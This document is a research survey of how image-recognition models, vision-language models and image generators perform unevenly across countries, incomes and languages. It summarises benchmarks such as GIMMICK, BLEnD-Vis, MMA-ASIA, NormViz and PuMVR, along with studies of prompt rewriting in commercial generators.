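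Gustafson and colleagues' annotators disagreed with 18.1% of the labels, so the team showed those photographs to people in several countries. People from the region where the photograph was taken rejected the label 49.1% of the time, and people from elsewhere rejected it 46.8% of the time. The team concluded that regional differences in what words mean are not a major problem. But both groups rejected nearly half of the disputed labels. If such labels are more common in photographs of poor homes, they could inflate the accuracy gap even if everyone agrees on what the words mean.

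The word used for an object can also affect which photographs people supply. According to Nwatu and colleagues, GeoDE's organisers at first received too few pictures of stoves, because some contributors did not think of what they cooked on as a "stove". The number rose after the organisers explained the term.

*Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) relabelled the Dollar Street photographs by function. A language model described what each labelled object is for, so "bed" became an object that provides a place to sleep. Two other models then identified what was in each photograph, which for "bed" might be a straw mat. On average, 38.25% of the photographs under a label showed something that did not match it. A language model also judged the matches, so the figure is approximate, and the paper does not break it down by income.

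The team then searched for photographs by function instead of by name, so a straw mat could count as something to sleep on even if it didn't resemble a "bed". The difference in recall between the richer and poorer halves of the photographs shrank by a median of 6 percentage points for CLIP and 11 for SigLIP 2. The slope of CLIP's scores against income also fell, from 0.004 to 0.002. That suggests a reduction of about half, but because both figures are heavily rounded, it could be anywhere from 29% to 67%.

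The gap shrank partly because results for richer homes got worse. Recall over all photographs was lower when prompts described an object's function instead of naming it, since a request for an object that cleans dishes also brought up plates and cutlery. For example, if recall fell from 60% to 50% in rich homes and from 30% to 26% in poor ones, the gap would shrink by 6 points even though the search had become worse for everyone. Prompts that combined name and function, such as "A dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils", worked better. CLIP's scores then hardly varied with income, and recall improved for poorer homes while falling slightly for richer ones.

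The experiment did not test whether a model recognises a straw mat when the label is "straw mat", which would be the most direct alternative. There are reasons to doubt that a model always would. The team searched the category lists of seven common datasets for the 100 rarest objects in its atlas, and 34 were in none of them, including the clay pot, the jerrycan and the charcoal stove. Some of the lists do include "stove", so a model could still learn the broader word.

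### Naming the country in the prompt

Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2025), in *Uplifting Lower-Income Data*, tried to improve recognition without new training data by changing the search text, for example to "This is a photo of cutlery from Cameroon" or "from a poor country". Their main model combined SigLIP's image encoder with a text encoder for 201 languages. The table shows the model's recall by household income, in percent. The rows for poor and rich countries are averages over all the countries in each group.

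| Search text | Poor | Lower-middle | Upper-middle | Rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no place | 22.4 | 35.9 | 45.6 | 43.6 |
| Translated into another language | 20.2 | 31.0 | 37.8 | 36.1 |
| Names a poor country | 31.2 | 30.7 | 25.5 | 21.9 |
| Names a rich country | 20.8 | 32.9 | 41.4 | 40.0 |
| Adds "a poor country" or similar | 29.6 | 34.0 | 32.6 | 27.9 |

Naming a poor country raised recall for the poorest homes, but it lowered recall for the richest ones so much that the gap reversed. The name seems to shift the search toward different homes without making the model better at recognising objects in general.

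Results are better when the place name is the photograph's own country. Average recall for the poorer half of the photographs rose from 30.3% to 41.6%, and with OpenAI's CLIP it rose from 25.4% to 45.0%. That is close to what the main model achieves for richer homes without any place name, so CLIP must already have learned something about what these objects look like in poorer countries. The gains were particularly large in Africa. This method requires knowing the country, which a phone could supply from its location but a program sorting pictures from the web usually could not.

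Mentioning poverty helped much less. With CLIP, adding "a poor country" raised recall from 25.4% to 30.0%. But adding a neutral phrase such as "a home" raised it to 28.3%, so more than half the improvement may come from adding any such phrase.

In 35 of 39 countries, recall for poorer homes was lower when searching in the country's own language than in English. Nwatu and colleagues point to weak translations and the small amount of training data in those languages. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well a model would do in Hausa or Nepali if it were trained on enough captions in those languages.

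### Why testing alone cannot divide up the gap

Richards and colleagues also took a model trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer, which turns a representation of a picture into a label. After training on some of the Dollar Street photographs, the model's accuracy on the others rose from 23.5% to 76.8%, and the gap between regions fell from 17.1 points to 5.5. Since the earlier layers stayed the same, they must already have distinguished many of the objects. Much of the original error came from matching those objects to Dollar Street's labels, which shows how hard it is to separate the effect of labels from that of training data.

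It is less clear whether the improvement carries over to other pictures. In the main results, the gap on GeoDE falls from 4.9 points to 1.6, but an appendix gives 4.3 for what appears to be the same training.

In another experiment, the team kept the number of training photographs constant and raised the share from Europe and the Americas from 50% to 100%. The accuracy gap between Europe and Africa roughly doubled. This is direct evidence that an unbalanced training set can cause a gap, at least on a small scale. But the photographs came from Dollar Street, so removing the African and Asian ones also removed most of the examples in which "toilet paper" means leaves. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of losing unfamiliar objects from the effect of losing unfamiliar uses of words.

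Testing a finished model does not show why it misidentifies an object. If it fails to recognise a straw mat labelled "bed" in a photo of a dark room, the cause may be that such mats are rare in the training data, that the mat is hard to see, that the label is poor, or some combination of these. Repeating the test with better labels and lighting would show how much of the accuracy gap between incomes and regions remains without those problems. To find out how much of the remaining gap comes from the training data, researchers have to train models that differ only in their data and give them all the same test.

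## Answering questions about culture from images

Naming household objects is a narrow test of cultural knowledge. Users of an AI assistant may also ask which festival a photograph shows or whether a pictured gift would offend a host. To answer, a model has to recognise what is in the picture, know something about it that the picture doesn't show, and understand the language of the question. A failure at any of these steps could cause a wrong answer.

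### How the tests are built

*Beyond 'One Language, One Script'* (Singh, Pawar and Reddiboina, 2026) describes a test called PuMVR and gives a typical question from it. The question, in Punjabi, accompanies a picture of a drum and asks for the name of this large, two-headed instrument used in Punjabi music. The options are tabla, dhol (the correct answer), dholki and mridangam, so a model guessing at random would be right a quarter of the time.

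For CVQA, the test on which CulturalPangea improved only slightly, people from the countries covered supplied the pictures and wrote the questions. It has about 10,000 multiple-choice questions in 31 languages, covering 30 countries. ALM-Bench is larger, with 22,763 questions of several kinds in 100 languages, covering 73 countries.

Hiring local people to write questions is expensive, so some teams use AI models for part of the work. Schneider, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *GIMMICK Globally Inclusive Multimodal Multitask Cultural Knowledge Benchmarking*, started from UNESCO's records of crafts, dances, rituals and other living traditions in 144 countries. GPT-4o wrote 17,369 questions about the pictures in those records. After automatic filters and two rounds of checks by people from all six of UNESCO's world regions, 2,233 questions remained.

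*BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used questions about everyday life that people in 16 countries and regions had already answered. It kept 313 question templates whose answers a picture could show, and used a Google image generator to make 4,916 pictures. A generator may draw a generic scene when its training data includes few pictures of a place. Accuracy differed by only 1.7% between generated pictures and real photographs, though that average could hide larger differences for rarely photographed regions.

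For *MMA-ASIA* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), local teams in eight Asian countries chose pictures from the web and wrote questions in their own languages. AI models translated the questions into English, and the teams corrected the translations.

The newest of these tests, *NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026), measures how well a model judges behaviour. In one example, a guest in Japan presents a plate decorated with four koi, which is offensive because the Japanese word for four sounds like the word for death. A second picture shows a plate with three koi, which has no such meaning. The model has to label each picture as culturally meaningful, offensive or neutral, and it gets credit for a pair only if both labels are right.

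| Test | Covers | Pictures | Questions | Answers | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIMMICK | 144 countries | UNESCO records | GPT-4o, with human checks | Free | English |
| BLEnD-Vis | 16 countries and regions | AI-generated | Earlier survey, reworded by GPT-4o | Multiple choice | English |
| MMA-ASIA | 8 Asian countries | Web pictures chosen locally | Local teams | Multiple choice | 10 languages |
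| NormViz | 16 countries | 93% AI-generated or AI-edited | Norms from earlier text tests | Three labels | English |
| PuMVR | Punjabi culture | AI-generated or freely reusable | Two native speakers | Multiple choice | Punjabi in three scripts |

Scores depend heavily on the question format. GPT-4o got 92.0% on the picture questions in BLEnD-Vis, where it chose from four options, and 25.4% on those in GIMMICK, where it had to supply the answer. Comparing regions within one test is therefore more useful than comparing scores from different tests.

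### Scores by region

Schneider and colleagues tested 20 vision-language models. The largest open models, with 72 to 78 billion parameters, averaged 24.0% on questions about Western Europe and North America and 9.3% on questions about sub-Saharan Africa. Their scores for Eastern Europe and for Asia and the Pacific were closer to the Western figure, and those for the Arab states and Latin America were in between. Even GPT-4o, the best model, scored only 31.6% on the Western questions. The questions draw on records from a UNESCO convention that the United States has not joined, so the Western lead presumably comes from European traditions rather than from the many American pictures on the web.

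Part of the African gap comes from the models not knowing where a picture was taken. When Schneider and colleagues told the models the country, scores rose by about half for most regions and nearly doubled for sub-Saharan Africa in two of the larger models. But even doubled, a score of 9.3% would still be lower than the Western score without the hint.

The ranking mostly reversed on an easier task, in which models only had to choose the region a tradition came from. Models scored lower on Western Europe and North America than on the other regions. A model can evidently place a mask or a dance in Africa without knowing what it is for, while a Western European tradition may be easy to confuse with an Eastern European one.

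The pattern in NormViz is less clear and doesn't follow a simple division between rich and poor countries. Yerukola and colleagues counted how many of the 21 models they tested did worse on a country than on the whole test. The count was 17 each for Kenya and India, 16 for Indonesia, and 15 each for the United States, China, Peru and Vietnam. It was only three to six each for Brazil, Argentina, Egypt and France.

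Within Asia, Zheng and colleagues found the highest average accuracy for South Korea (64.0%) and Vietnam (63.0%). Accuracy was lower for China and India, and lower still for Mongolia. The paper reports that most scores on the test were below 50%, so these averages may cover only the stronger models. Zheng and colleagues suggest that Korean pop culture and Vietnam's heavy use of social media have produced a lot of training data, but they did not measure how much.

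### The United Kingdom and Ethiopia

BLEnD-Vis has three questions about each fact. For example, the first might ask which of four foods people in Ethiopia commonly eat at a festival. The second would name the food and ask for the region. The third would also ask for the region, but show a picture of the food instead of naming it. The table shows the average accuracy of 12 models, in percent, for 11 of the 16 regions.

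| Place | Region named, choose the thing | Thing named, choose the region | Thing pictured, choose the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64.9 | 77.4 | 80.9 |
| United Kingdom | 66.0 | 70.0 | 81.2 |
| China | 61.9 | 67.8 | 82.2 |
| South Korea | 58.6 | 67.0 | 78.2 |
| Indonesia | 52.8 | 59.0 | 73.5 |
| Northern Nigeria | 44.4 | 48.3 | 67.1 |
| Ethiopia | 43.8 | 37.5 | 64.7 |
| West Java (Indonesia) | 44.2 | 44.3 | 59.3 |
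| Assam (India) | 46.6 | 38.0 | 57.1 |
| North Korea | 49.5 | 35.5 | 55.5 |
| Algeria | 50.7 | 36.8 | 53.3 |

In the first format, which has no pictures, the models averaged 66.0% for the United Kingdom and 43.8% for Ethiopia. These scores understate the gap because random guessing would still get 25%. If a model can answer a fraction k of the questions and guesses the rest, its score is k + (1 − k) ÷ 4. Solving for k gives 55% for the United Kingdom and 25% for Ethiopia, so on this rough calculation the share of questions about daily life that the models can answer without guessing is more than twice as high for the United Kingdom as for Ethiopia. With pictures, the same calculation gives 75% and 53%.

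The gap is 22 points when the question names the region, about 32 when it names the thing, and 16 when it shows a picture. Naming the thing instead of the region raised the American score by 12 points and lowered the Ethiopian score by 6, although the facts were the same.

Guessing could explain some of that change. When the options are regions, an unsure model may choose the most familiar one. A model that always chose the United States when unsure would get every American question right, even about things it had never encountered, and would lose points elsewhere whenever the United States was among the wrong options. Tan and colleagues also suspect that models default to well-represented regions. This problem affects the first format less, so its 22-point gap is probably the better measure of what the models know.

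### Two models on China

With pictures, the models' scores on China varied widely. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 95.3%, while Google's PaliGemma 2 scored 61.7%. The gap may exist because each company trained mostly on pictures from its own part of the world. If so, Qwen2.5-VL should do unusually well on China compared with its own results elsewhere, and PaliGemma 2 should not.

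| Model | Developer | All regions | China | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Alibaba, China | 84.9 | 95.3 | 10 |
| Molmo 7B | Allen Institute for AI, United States | 72.4 | 83.6 | 11 |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | Google, United States | 54.4 | 61.7 | 7 |
| Average of 12 models | | 69.8 | 82.2 | 12 |

All three models do better on China than overall, by similar margins. Qwen2.5-VL had less room to improve because its overall score was already high, but the table gives no evidence that it specializes in China. PaliGemma 2 did poorly nearly everywhere, including the United States, where it scored 64.0%.

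PaliGemma 2 seems to have struggled mainly with the form of the question. Tan and colleagues trained it further on text-only questions that named a thing and asked for its region, then tested it on different questions that included pictures. Its accuracy rose from 52.7% to 92.6%. This training cannot have taught the model what Chinese food looks like, so it must already have been able to tell many of the pictures apart.

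A developer's nationality is also a poor guide to where its training images came from. According to Yerukola and colleagues, the image encoder in Qwen2.5-VL was trained on DataComp, and the next version, Qwen3-VL, uses Google's SigLIP 2, which was trained on WebLI. Nationality may be a better guide to the training text, since Schneider and colleagues note that the Qwen models were trained on a great deal of Chinese text.

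### Separating language from knowledge

A model may answer a question in Mongolian incorrectly because it lacks information about Mongolia or because it processes the language poorly. To separate these causes, Zheng and colleagues asked each question in both English and a local language. Models usually scored higher in English than in languages with little training data. This advantage shrank or reversed for Chinese and Japanese, partly because some local names have no standard English form. GPT-4o answered 71.4% of the text questions about Korea correctly in Korean, compared with 68.8% in English.

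The country averages for MMA-ASIA already account for models being weak in a local language, because Zheng and colleagues used each model's score in its best language for each country. Mongolia still came last, so the models' weak Mongolian cannot be the whole explanation. It may still contribute, since the English versions of the questions are translations and could have lost some meaning.

Models often answered the same question differently in different languages. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same answer in Mongolian and English, whether or not it was right, for 65.2% of the questions about Mongolia, and every open model did so for fewer than half. On the picture questions for Singapore, Gemini 2.5 Pro's English answers matched its Chinese, Malay and Tamil answers 55% to 64% of the time, but its answers matched across all four languages on at most 45% of the questions.

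To find out why Claude got 232 English questions wrong, Zheng and colleagues split each one into three to eight simpler questions. In 62.1% of cases, Claude got at least one of the simpler questions wrong. In 35.3%, it answered them all correctly and then solved the original question. In the remaining 2.6%, it had all the facts but still failed to combine them. For a smaller open model, Qwen3-30B, the figures were 70.8%, 18.5% and 10.7%. These results suggest that most of the errors came from missing knowledge, even in English.

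Script can cause problems of its own. People in India mostly write Punjabi in Gurmukhi, people in Pakistan use Shahmukhi (a form of the Arabic script), and many people abroad or online use Roman letters. PuMVR contains the same 375 questions in all three scripts. Singh and colleagues tested ten models, and these are some of the results, in percent.

| Model | Gurmukhi | Roman | Shahmukhi | Right in all three |
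|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.9 | 92.3 | 88.5 | 85.6 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 86.9 | 86.7 | 78.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.5 | 85.8 | 84.8 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 62.1 | 60.3 | 45.9 | 27.5 |
| Average of ten models | 76.3 | 74.1 | 68.6 | 53.8 |

Shahmukhi has the lowest average, although by Singh and colleagues' estimate it has the most users. GPT-4o scored 4.2 points lower in Shahmukhi than in Gurmukhi without the pictures and 4.3 points lower with them, so adding the pictures didn't help close the gap.

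The test may overstate the effect of script on understanding. Models had to copy the chosen option exactly, so a mistake in writing Shahmukhi counted as a wrong answer. The team also wrote the questions in Gurmukhi and Roman first and then translated them into Shahmukhi, which may have made the wording less natural. Still, the writing system alone produced a gap of about 8 points, so a low score in a local language doesn't prove that a model lacks facts about the culture.

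### Knowing about a thing and recognising it

The gap that Nikandrou and colleagues found in Gemma 3 between describing cultural items from their names and recognising them in pictures was even larger in GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 scored 90.5 when asked to describe an item from its name, but 44.6 when asked to name the item in a picture. On factual questions, it scored 67.7 when given the name and 40.2 when given the picture. Names that contain part of the answer make describing an item easier, but they are unlikely to explain a 46-point difference.

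NormViz produced a similar result. GPT-5.2 labelled both pictures correctly in 22.7% of pairs. When Yerukola and colleagues replaced the pictures with written descriptions, this rose to 45.3%. Part of the gain probably came from the wording, since a phrase such as "chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice" directs attention to the detail that matters. Even with the descriptions, the model failed on more than half of the pairs, so it also lacks knowledge of the norms or has trouble applying it.

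Zheng and colleagues give an example of a model missing the important detail. A question in Chinese asked who was the master of the person in a picture. The person was the god Erlang Shen, recognisable by the dog that accompanies him. The model, Qwen2.5-VL, focused on the human figure mentioned in the question and overlooked the dog in the corner.

Pictures had the opposite effect in BLEnD-Vis, raising average accuracy from 52.0% to 69.8%. The model only has to identify the region in that test, and a picture of a dish may also show tableware, clothing or buildings that suggest where it is from. This background is less useful in the NormViz and Nikandrou tests, where the model has to identify the dish or judge the gift. The BLEnD-Vis scores with pictures therefore probably overstate how well models recognise the main subject of a picture.

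### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

Average scores have risen. On NormViz, GPT-4o labelled 16.3% of pairs correctly, GPT-5.2 (from December 2025) 22.7%, and Gemini 3 Flash 25.3%. Random guessing would get one pair in nine right, or 11%. Newer models have since replaced these and may do considerably better.

Gemini 3 Flash scored much higher than GPT-5.2 on recognising offensive behaviour, with an F1 score of 0.54 compared with 0.18, a difference that the overall scores don't show. GPT-5.2's F1 score rose to 0.57 when it had written descriptions instead of pictures. This suggests that it was more likely often failing to detect what was wrong in the scene than avoiding calling another culture's behaviour offensive.

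It is much less clear whether the gap between regions has narrowed. The country counts from NormViz combine 21 models, most of them small and open, so they provide little information about GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash. GIMMICK compares models of different sizes, which is a rough substitute for comparing older and newer ones. On average, the smallest models scored 63% lower for sub-Saharan Africa than for the West, while the commercial models scored 42% lower.

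Whether that is progress depends on how one measures the gap. Suppose a small model scores 10% on Western questions and 3.7% on African ones, and a better model scores 30% and 17.4%. The relative gap shrinks from 63% to 42%, but the gap in points doubles from 6.3 to 12.6. The second model serves users in both places better, but it still serves African users much worse than Western ones.

Extra training sometimes helps the weakest regions most. Yerukola and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL 4B, on 64,000 AI-generated pictures with explanations of the behaviour they showed. Its overall accuracy rose from 14.9% to 27.7%, slightly above that of Gemini 3 Flash. Accuracy rose by 15 to 25 points in southern Asia, South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, and by 8 to 11 points in Europe, but fell by 11.5 points in Argentina.

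The model may have learned more about the task than about the cultures, since the training pictures covered different norms from those in the test. When the model was instead trained on the tested norms, using a smaller set of pictures, accuracy was only 0.7 points higher than with the same amount of training on other norms. This suggests that part of the original gap between regions came from the model's unfamiliarity with the task rather than with local customs.

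### Objections to country scores

Some questions can be answered without their pictures. The question about the drum describes the instrument in enough detail that a person who knows Punjabi music could probably answer it from the text alone. GPT-4o answered 74.1% of PuMVR questions correctly in Gurmukhi without the pictures, compared with 90.9% with them. Such questions can also make a gap in recognition look smaller. If models could answer half of the questions about every country from the text alone, a 20-point difference between countries on the other half would appear as only 10 points in the total. NormViz largely avoids this problem because both pictures in a pair come with the same question but require different labels. Nikandrou and colleagues removed the factual questions that GPT-5.2 could answer without the image.

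Models can also answer multiple-choice questions correctly by ruling out the other options. Zheng and colleagues asked models to explain their choices and used a language model to compare the explanations with the facts each question required. For Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini, between 5% and 20% of correct answers came with an explanation that contradicted those facts or left them out. Open-ended questions avoid this problem, but correct answers to them can be marked wrong. GIMMICK accepts an answer only if it begins with the expected words, so a different spelling of a local term counts as wrong. This could lower the scores for places whose terms have several English spellings, though the regional pattern remained when Schneider and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the answers more leniently.

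A more serious problem is that the questions about one country may be harder than those about another. In MMA-ASIA, where each national team wrote its own questions, models did better on South Korea than on China. In BLEnD-Vis, which uses the same question templates for every country, they did better on China than on South Korea in all three formats. The two tests used different models and subjects, but the reversal is what we would expect if the Chinese team had written harder questions. The United States ranks at the top of one table but is among the harder countries in NormViz, where it has only 92 pairs compared with Vietnam's 410.

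Shared templates reduce this problem but don't remove it, because the wrong options can still be easier to rule out for some countries. Small samples make the problem worse. GIMMICK's 2,233 picture questions cover 144 countries, or about 16 each, and Schneider and colleagues warn against judging single countries from them. The large difference between Western countries and sub-Saharan Africa is more reliable than any one country's exact rank.

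Finally, a country is a poor stand-in for a culture. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) cites a survey of 105 tests of cultural alignment, which found that the tests focus on majority populations, dominant languages and national categories. Punjabi speakers live in both India and Pakistan, so separate averages for the two countries would divide them and mix each part with many other groups.

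BLEnD-Vis includes both Indonesia and one of its provinces, West Java, so it gives some idea of how far accuracy for a region can fall below the national average. On questions with pictures, the models averaged 73.5% for Indonesia and 59.3% for West Java. This 14-point gap is nearly as large as the one between the United Kingdom and Ethiopia. The question format may explain some of it, since a model that recognises a West Javanese dish as Indonesian can still answer wrongly if both places are among the options. But the models also scored 9 points lower for West Java when the question named the region and asked for the item, where that confusion cannot arise.

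## How image generators depict different countries

Image generators turn a written description, called a prompt, into a picture, whereas recognition models turn pictures into labels or answers. Generators also learn from image-text pairs, and Stable Diffusion v1.3 is especially useful to researchers because it was trained only on the English part of LAION's public collection. Researchers test which countries' houses appear when a prompt such as "a house" names no country. When the prompt does name a country, they test whether the pictures are realistic and as varied as that country's real houses.

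### When the prompt names no country

*Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models* (Basu, Babu and Pruthi, 2023) reports a survey of 540 people in 27 countries. Each person looked at 80 pictures and rated from 1 to 5 how well each one reflected their own surroundings. Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 generated the pictures, which showed ten common things, including houses, kitchens and weddings. Half the prompts named the person's country and half named no country.

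When the prompt named no country, Stable Diffusion's pictures scored highest in the United States (3.46), India (3.03), Canada (2.91) and the United Kingdom (2.88), and lowest in Japan (1.94). Naming the country raised the average score from 2.44 to 3.19 for Stable Diffusion and from 2.34 to 3.78 for DALL-E 2.

These scores are ratings, so they do not measure how often each country appears. The same picture of a suburban street could get a 4 from an American and a 3 from a Canadian. The sample also included only one African country, South Africa. Across the 27 countries, scores for prompts without a country name correlated with population (0.64) but not with GDP per person. India and the United States, the two most populous countries in the sample, probably account for much of the link with population.

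*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) compared the pictures themselves, using five newer open generators and six countries: the United States, China, Korea, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The researchers grouped pictures that looked alike, then compared how each country's pictures were spread over the groups. Pictures made without a country name were closest to the American ones, with a similarity of 0.892. The next closest pair was China and Korea, at 0.888. Because the United States was the only Western country included, the test could not tell an American default from a broadly Western one.

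*Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) reports that 99% of the pictures generated from prompts about a beautiful town or city showed Western places, both in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and in the newer FLUX.1. In Google's image search, about 62% of the pictures for places described positively showed Western places.

Image generators may exaggerate the imbalance in their training data less than they appear to. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) compared the gender of people in various jobs in Stable Diffusion's pictures and in its training data, LAION. The model at first seemed to exaggerate the imbalance, but some of the captions mentioned gender and the prompts did not. When the comparison used only captions that didn't mention gender, most of the exaggeration disappeared.

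The prompt "a house" most resembles captions that name no place. These make up over half of the captions audited in LAION, and nobody knows which countries their pictures come from. A caption audit therefore cannot show whether a generator's default images exaggerate the imbalance between countries in its training data or just reproduce it.

### Realism and variety in Stable Diffusion

Generated pictures are easier to compare with the training data when the prompt names a country, because some training captions name the same one. After their caption audit, Basu and colleagues had Stable Diffusion v1.3 make 250 pictures for each object and country, from prompts such as "photo of a kitchen in Morocco". They compared these with real pictures from LAION whose captions were at most ten tokens (words or parts of words) long, to match the short prompts. On average, the real pictures were about 2.7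 times as varied, as measured by the Vendi score.

The team also measured the realism and coverage of the generated pictures, using precision and recall. Precision, the measure of realism, is the share of generated pictures that resemble at least one real picture. Recall, the measure of coverage, is the share of real pictures that resemble at least one generated picture. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) introduced the idea, and *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) supplied the rule for resemblance that Basu and colleagues describe. Each real picture gets a circle reaching to its k-th nearest neighbour among the real pictures, and a generated picture counts as realistic if it falls inside any circle. For recall, the circles go around the generated pictures instead.

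Suppose five real kitchens lie at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 on a line. The circle around each one reaches its nearest neighbour, so its radius is 2. Four generated kitchens at 4.7, 4.9, 5.1 and 5.3 are all inside these circles, so precision is 100%. The circles around the generated kitchens have a radius of 0.2 and contain only the real kitchen at 5, so recall is 20%.

Stable Diffusion had moderate to high precision and near-zero recall on every continent. Its pictures of a country usually looked plausible but repeated a narrow range of scenes.

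Near-zero recall overstates how much is missing, though, because when generated pictures are very alike, their circles are tiny and exclude near matches. In the example, recall would have been zero if the real kitchen at 5 had been at 5.6, even though the generated kitchen at 5.3 would still look much like it.

Recall was also near zero for continents with plenty of training pictures, so a shortage of them cannot be the whole explanation. Basu and colleagues point out that the prompts contained less detail than many real captions, and that generated pictures were often close-ups while web pictures show objects in many settings. Stable Diffusion also normally uses a setting called guidance, which makes pictures match the prompt more closely but reduces their variety.

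Generated pictures of cars in India tended to show old, dilapidated vehicles, while the real pictures in the training data showed many kinds. This suggests that some variety is lost between the data and the output. The team did not train a second model on different data, so the experiment cannot show how much more balanced training data would help.

### Wealth, upkeep and variety in newer generators

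Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDiv*, tested FLUX.1 and three later versions of Stable Diffusion. With each generator, they made 250 pictures of each of 10 objects, including houses, cars and stoves, for each of 16 countries, or 160,000 pictures in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the wealth shown in each picture from 1 (impoverished) to 5 (luxury) and the object's upkeep from 1 (severely damaged) to 5 (excellent). It also answered questions about the object, such as the shape of a roof, and about the background, such as the type of road.

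The team turned the answers to each question into a diversity score:

diversity = (exp(H) − 1) ÷ (number of possible answers − 1)

Here H is the entropy of the answers, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of pictures with a given answer. If a country's houses are split evenly between two of four possible roof types, exp(H) is 2 and the score is (2 − 1) ÷ (4 − 1) = 0.33. The score is 0 if all the roofs are the same and 1 if all four types are equally common.

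Images of India, Nigeria and Colombia looked poorest, with average ratings of 2.31 for wealth and 3.34 for upkeep. Those of Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom looked richest, averaging 3.53 for wealth and 4.30 for upkeep. Some details hardly varied within a country. A dirt or gravel road appeared in 77% of the car pictures for Nigeria, and a paved road in 85% of those for the United States. Of the Egyptian houses generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5, 99% were stone.

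Lower wealth ratings for Nigeria than for Japan are not necessarily wrong, since Nigeria is much poorer. The ratings for Nigeria are also less certain, because the team could not find raters there or in Turkey to check Gemini's ratings. For the other countries, Gemini's ratings had rank correlations of 0.76 for wealth and 0.69 for upkeep with ratings by people from the country shown.

The generated pictures' lack of variety is a clearer fault. They scored 0.44 for variety of objects, compared with 0.60 for the real photographs in GeoDE. For variety of upkeep, they scored 0.34, compared with 0.61 for the photographs. The range of wealth was similar in both, perhaps because GeoDE's photographers were all internet users.

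Newer generators did not produce more varied images. The variety score for objects was 0.51 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 0.40 for version 3.5. FLUX.1 made nearly everything look well kept, which made differences between countries less apparent. Its images had an average upkeep rating of 4.73 out of 5 and a variety score for upkeep of only 0.15. The developer has not published FLUX.1's training data, so the cause could be either the choice of training pictures or later adjustments to the model.

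Generated images of the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and India were the least varied of the 16 countries, while those of Egypt and Colombia were among the most varied. This suggests that variety does not depend mainly on how many pictures of a country a model trained on, since the United States and the United Kingdom should then have ranked high. The correlation between variety and total GDP was −0.27. With only 16 countries, that is too weak to show that richer countries get less varied pictures, but it does not support the claim that they get more varied ones.

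### What short prompts fail to bring out

A generator may have learned more about a place than its images show when the prompt is short. *AI's Blind Spots* (2025) found that open generators distinguish between places within the United States when the prompt names them, but lose much of that variety when it names only the country. A lack of data is unlikely to be the reason, because the United States is the best-represented country in the English-caption collections.

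*Where Culture Fades* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that pictures from two multilingual generators were easier to link to a culture when the prompt named it. Some prompts named only a thing, such as a building, while others added a cultural description, such as "Italian". Other AI models then matched each picture to one of 15 languages or regions. With the description, they correctly matched 44.4% of one generator's pictures and 35.6% of the other's, well above the results without it.

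Shi and colleagues then searched the second generator for units that responded to cultural words. Switching these units off cut the score from 35.6% to 7.7%, close to the score from random guessing. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen units cut it only to 33.0%. The team concludes that the generators contain the cultural knowledge but do not activate it.

The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The generators had clearly learned something about each culture, but even with the description, more than half of the pictures were not recognisable as coming from the right culture. A stereotyped picture can also be easy to recognise, so a higher score does not prove that a generator has learned how people in a country live.

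### Hidden rewriting of prompts

In many commercial generators, a language model rewrites the user's prompt before the image model receives it. Tests of open models don't cover this step, and users usually cannot see the new prompt or turn the rewriting off. For "an opposition politician in Australia", DALL-E 3's rewritten prompt added the Sydney Opera House and a koala.

*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) introduces WORLDVIEW, a test for auditing this step. It starts with 280 English prompts for everyday scenes that name no country. The team then added a place to each prompt and translated it where necessary, covering 31 combinations of place and language in 15 languages. They sent all 8,960 prompts, including the originals, to DALL-E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, which all return the rewritten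 prompts to software developers.

For each scene, the team measured the distance in meaning between the rewritten prompt for a place and the rewritten prompt with no place specified, where 0 means the same meaning. The distance was smallest for the United States (0.21 to 0.31, depending on the system), followed by the United Kingdom and Germany. It was largest for Finland, at up to 0.47. The distances were larger for English prompts about India and Australia than for German prompts about Germany, so the language of the prompt does not fully explain the ranking.

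The rewriting also repeated the same few details across unrelated subjects. This was worst for Switzerland and the Nordic countries, where 77% to 96% of the prompts contained at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words, such as "snow" and "chalet". The rewriting also added pyramids to prompts about Egypt and sombreros to prompts about Mexico. The pattern does not simply follow wealth, since Switzerland and Finland are both rich.

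To test whether GPT-Image's rewriting of prompts changed the pictures, Urman and colleagues gave both the original and the rewritten prompts to two open generators that do not rewrite prompts, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2. They used English prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, and had another model describe the pictures. With FLUX.2, the word "desert" appeared in none of the descriptions for Australia with the original prompts and in 14.3% with the rewritten ones. For India, "kurta", a long shirt, rose from 7.8% to 16.7% of descriptions. The generator and its settings were the same each time, so these differences cannot come from its training pictures.

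In the same study, rewriting also moved the pictures further from those made without a country name. But with FLUX.2, the typical shift was largest for the United States and smallest for India, so this measure may mostly reflect added detail. The specific words are better evidence of stereotyping.

India was a partial exception, because the open generators drew bindis, dhotis and curry even from the original prompts. Those stereotypes came from the image models and could well reflect their training pictures. In the three commercial systems, 33% to 46% of the words that distinguished a country's pictures also distinguished its rewritten prompts. This overlap does not prove that the rewriting introduced those features, since the image model might have added them anyway.

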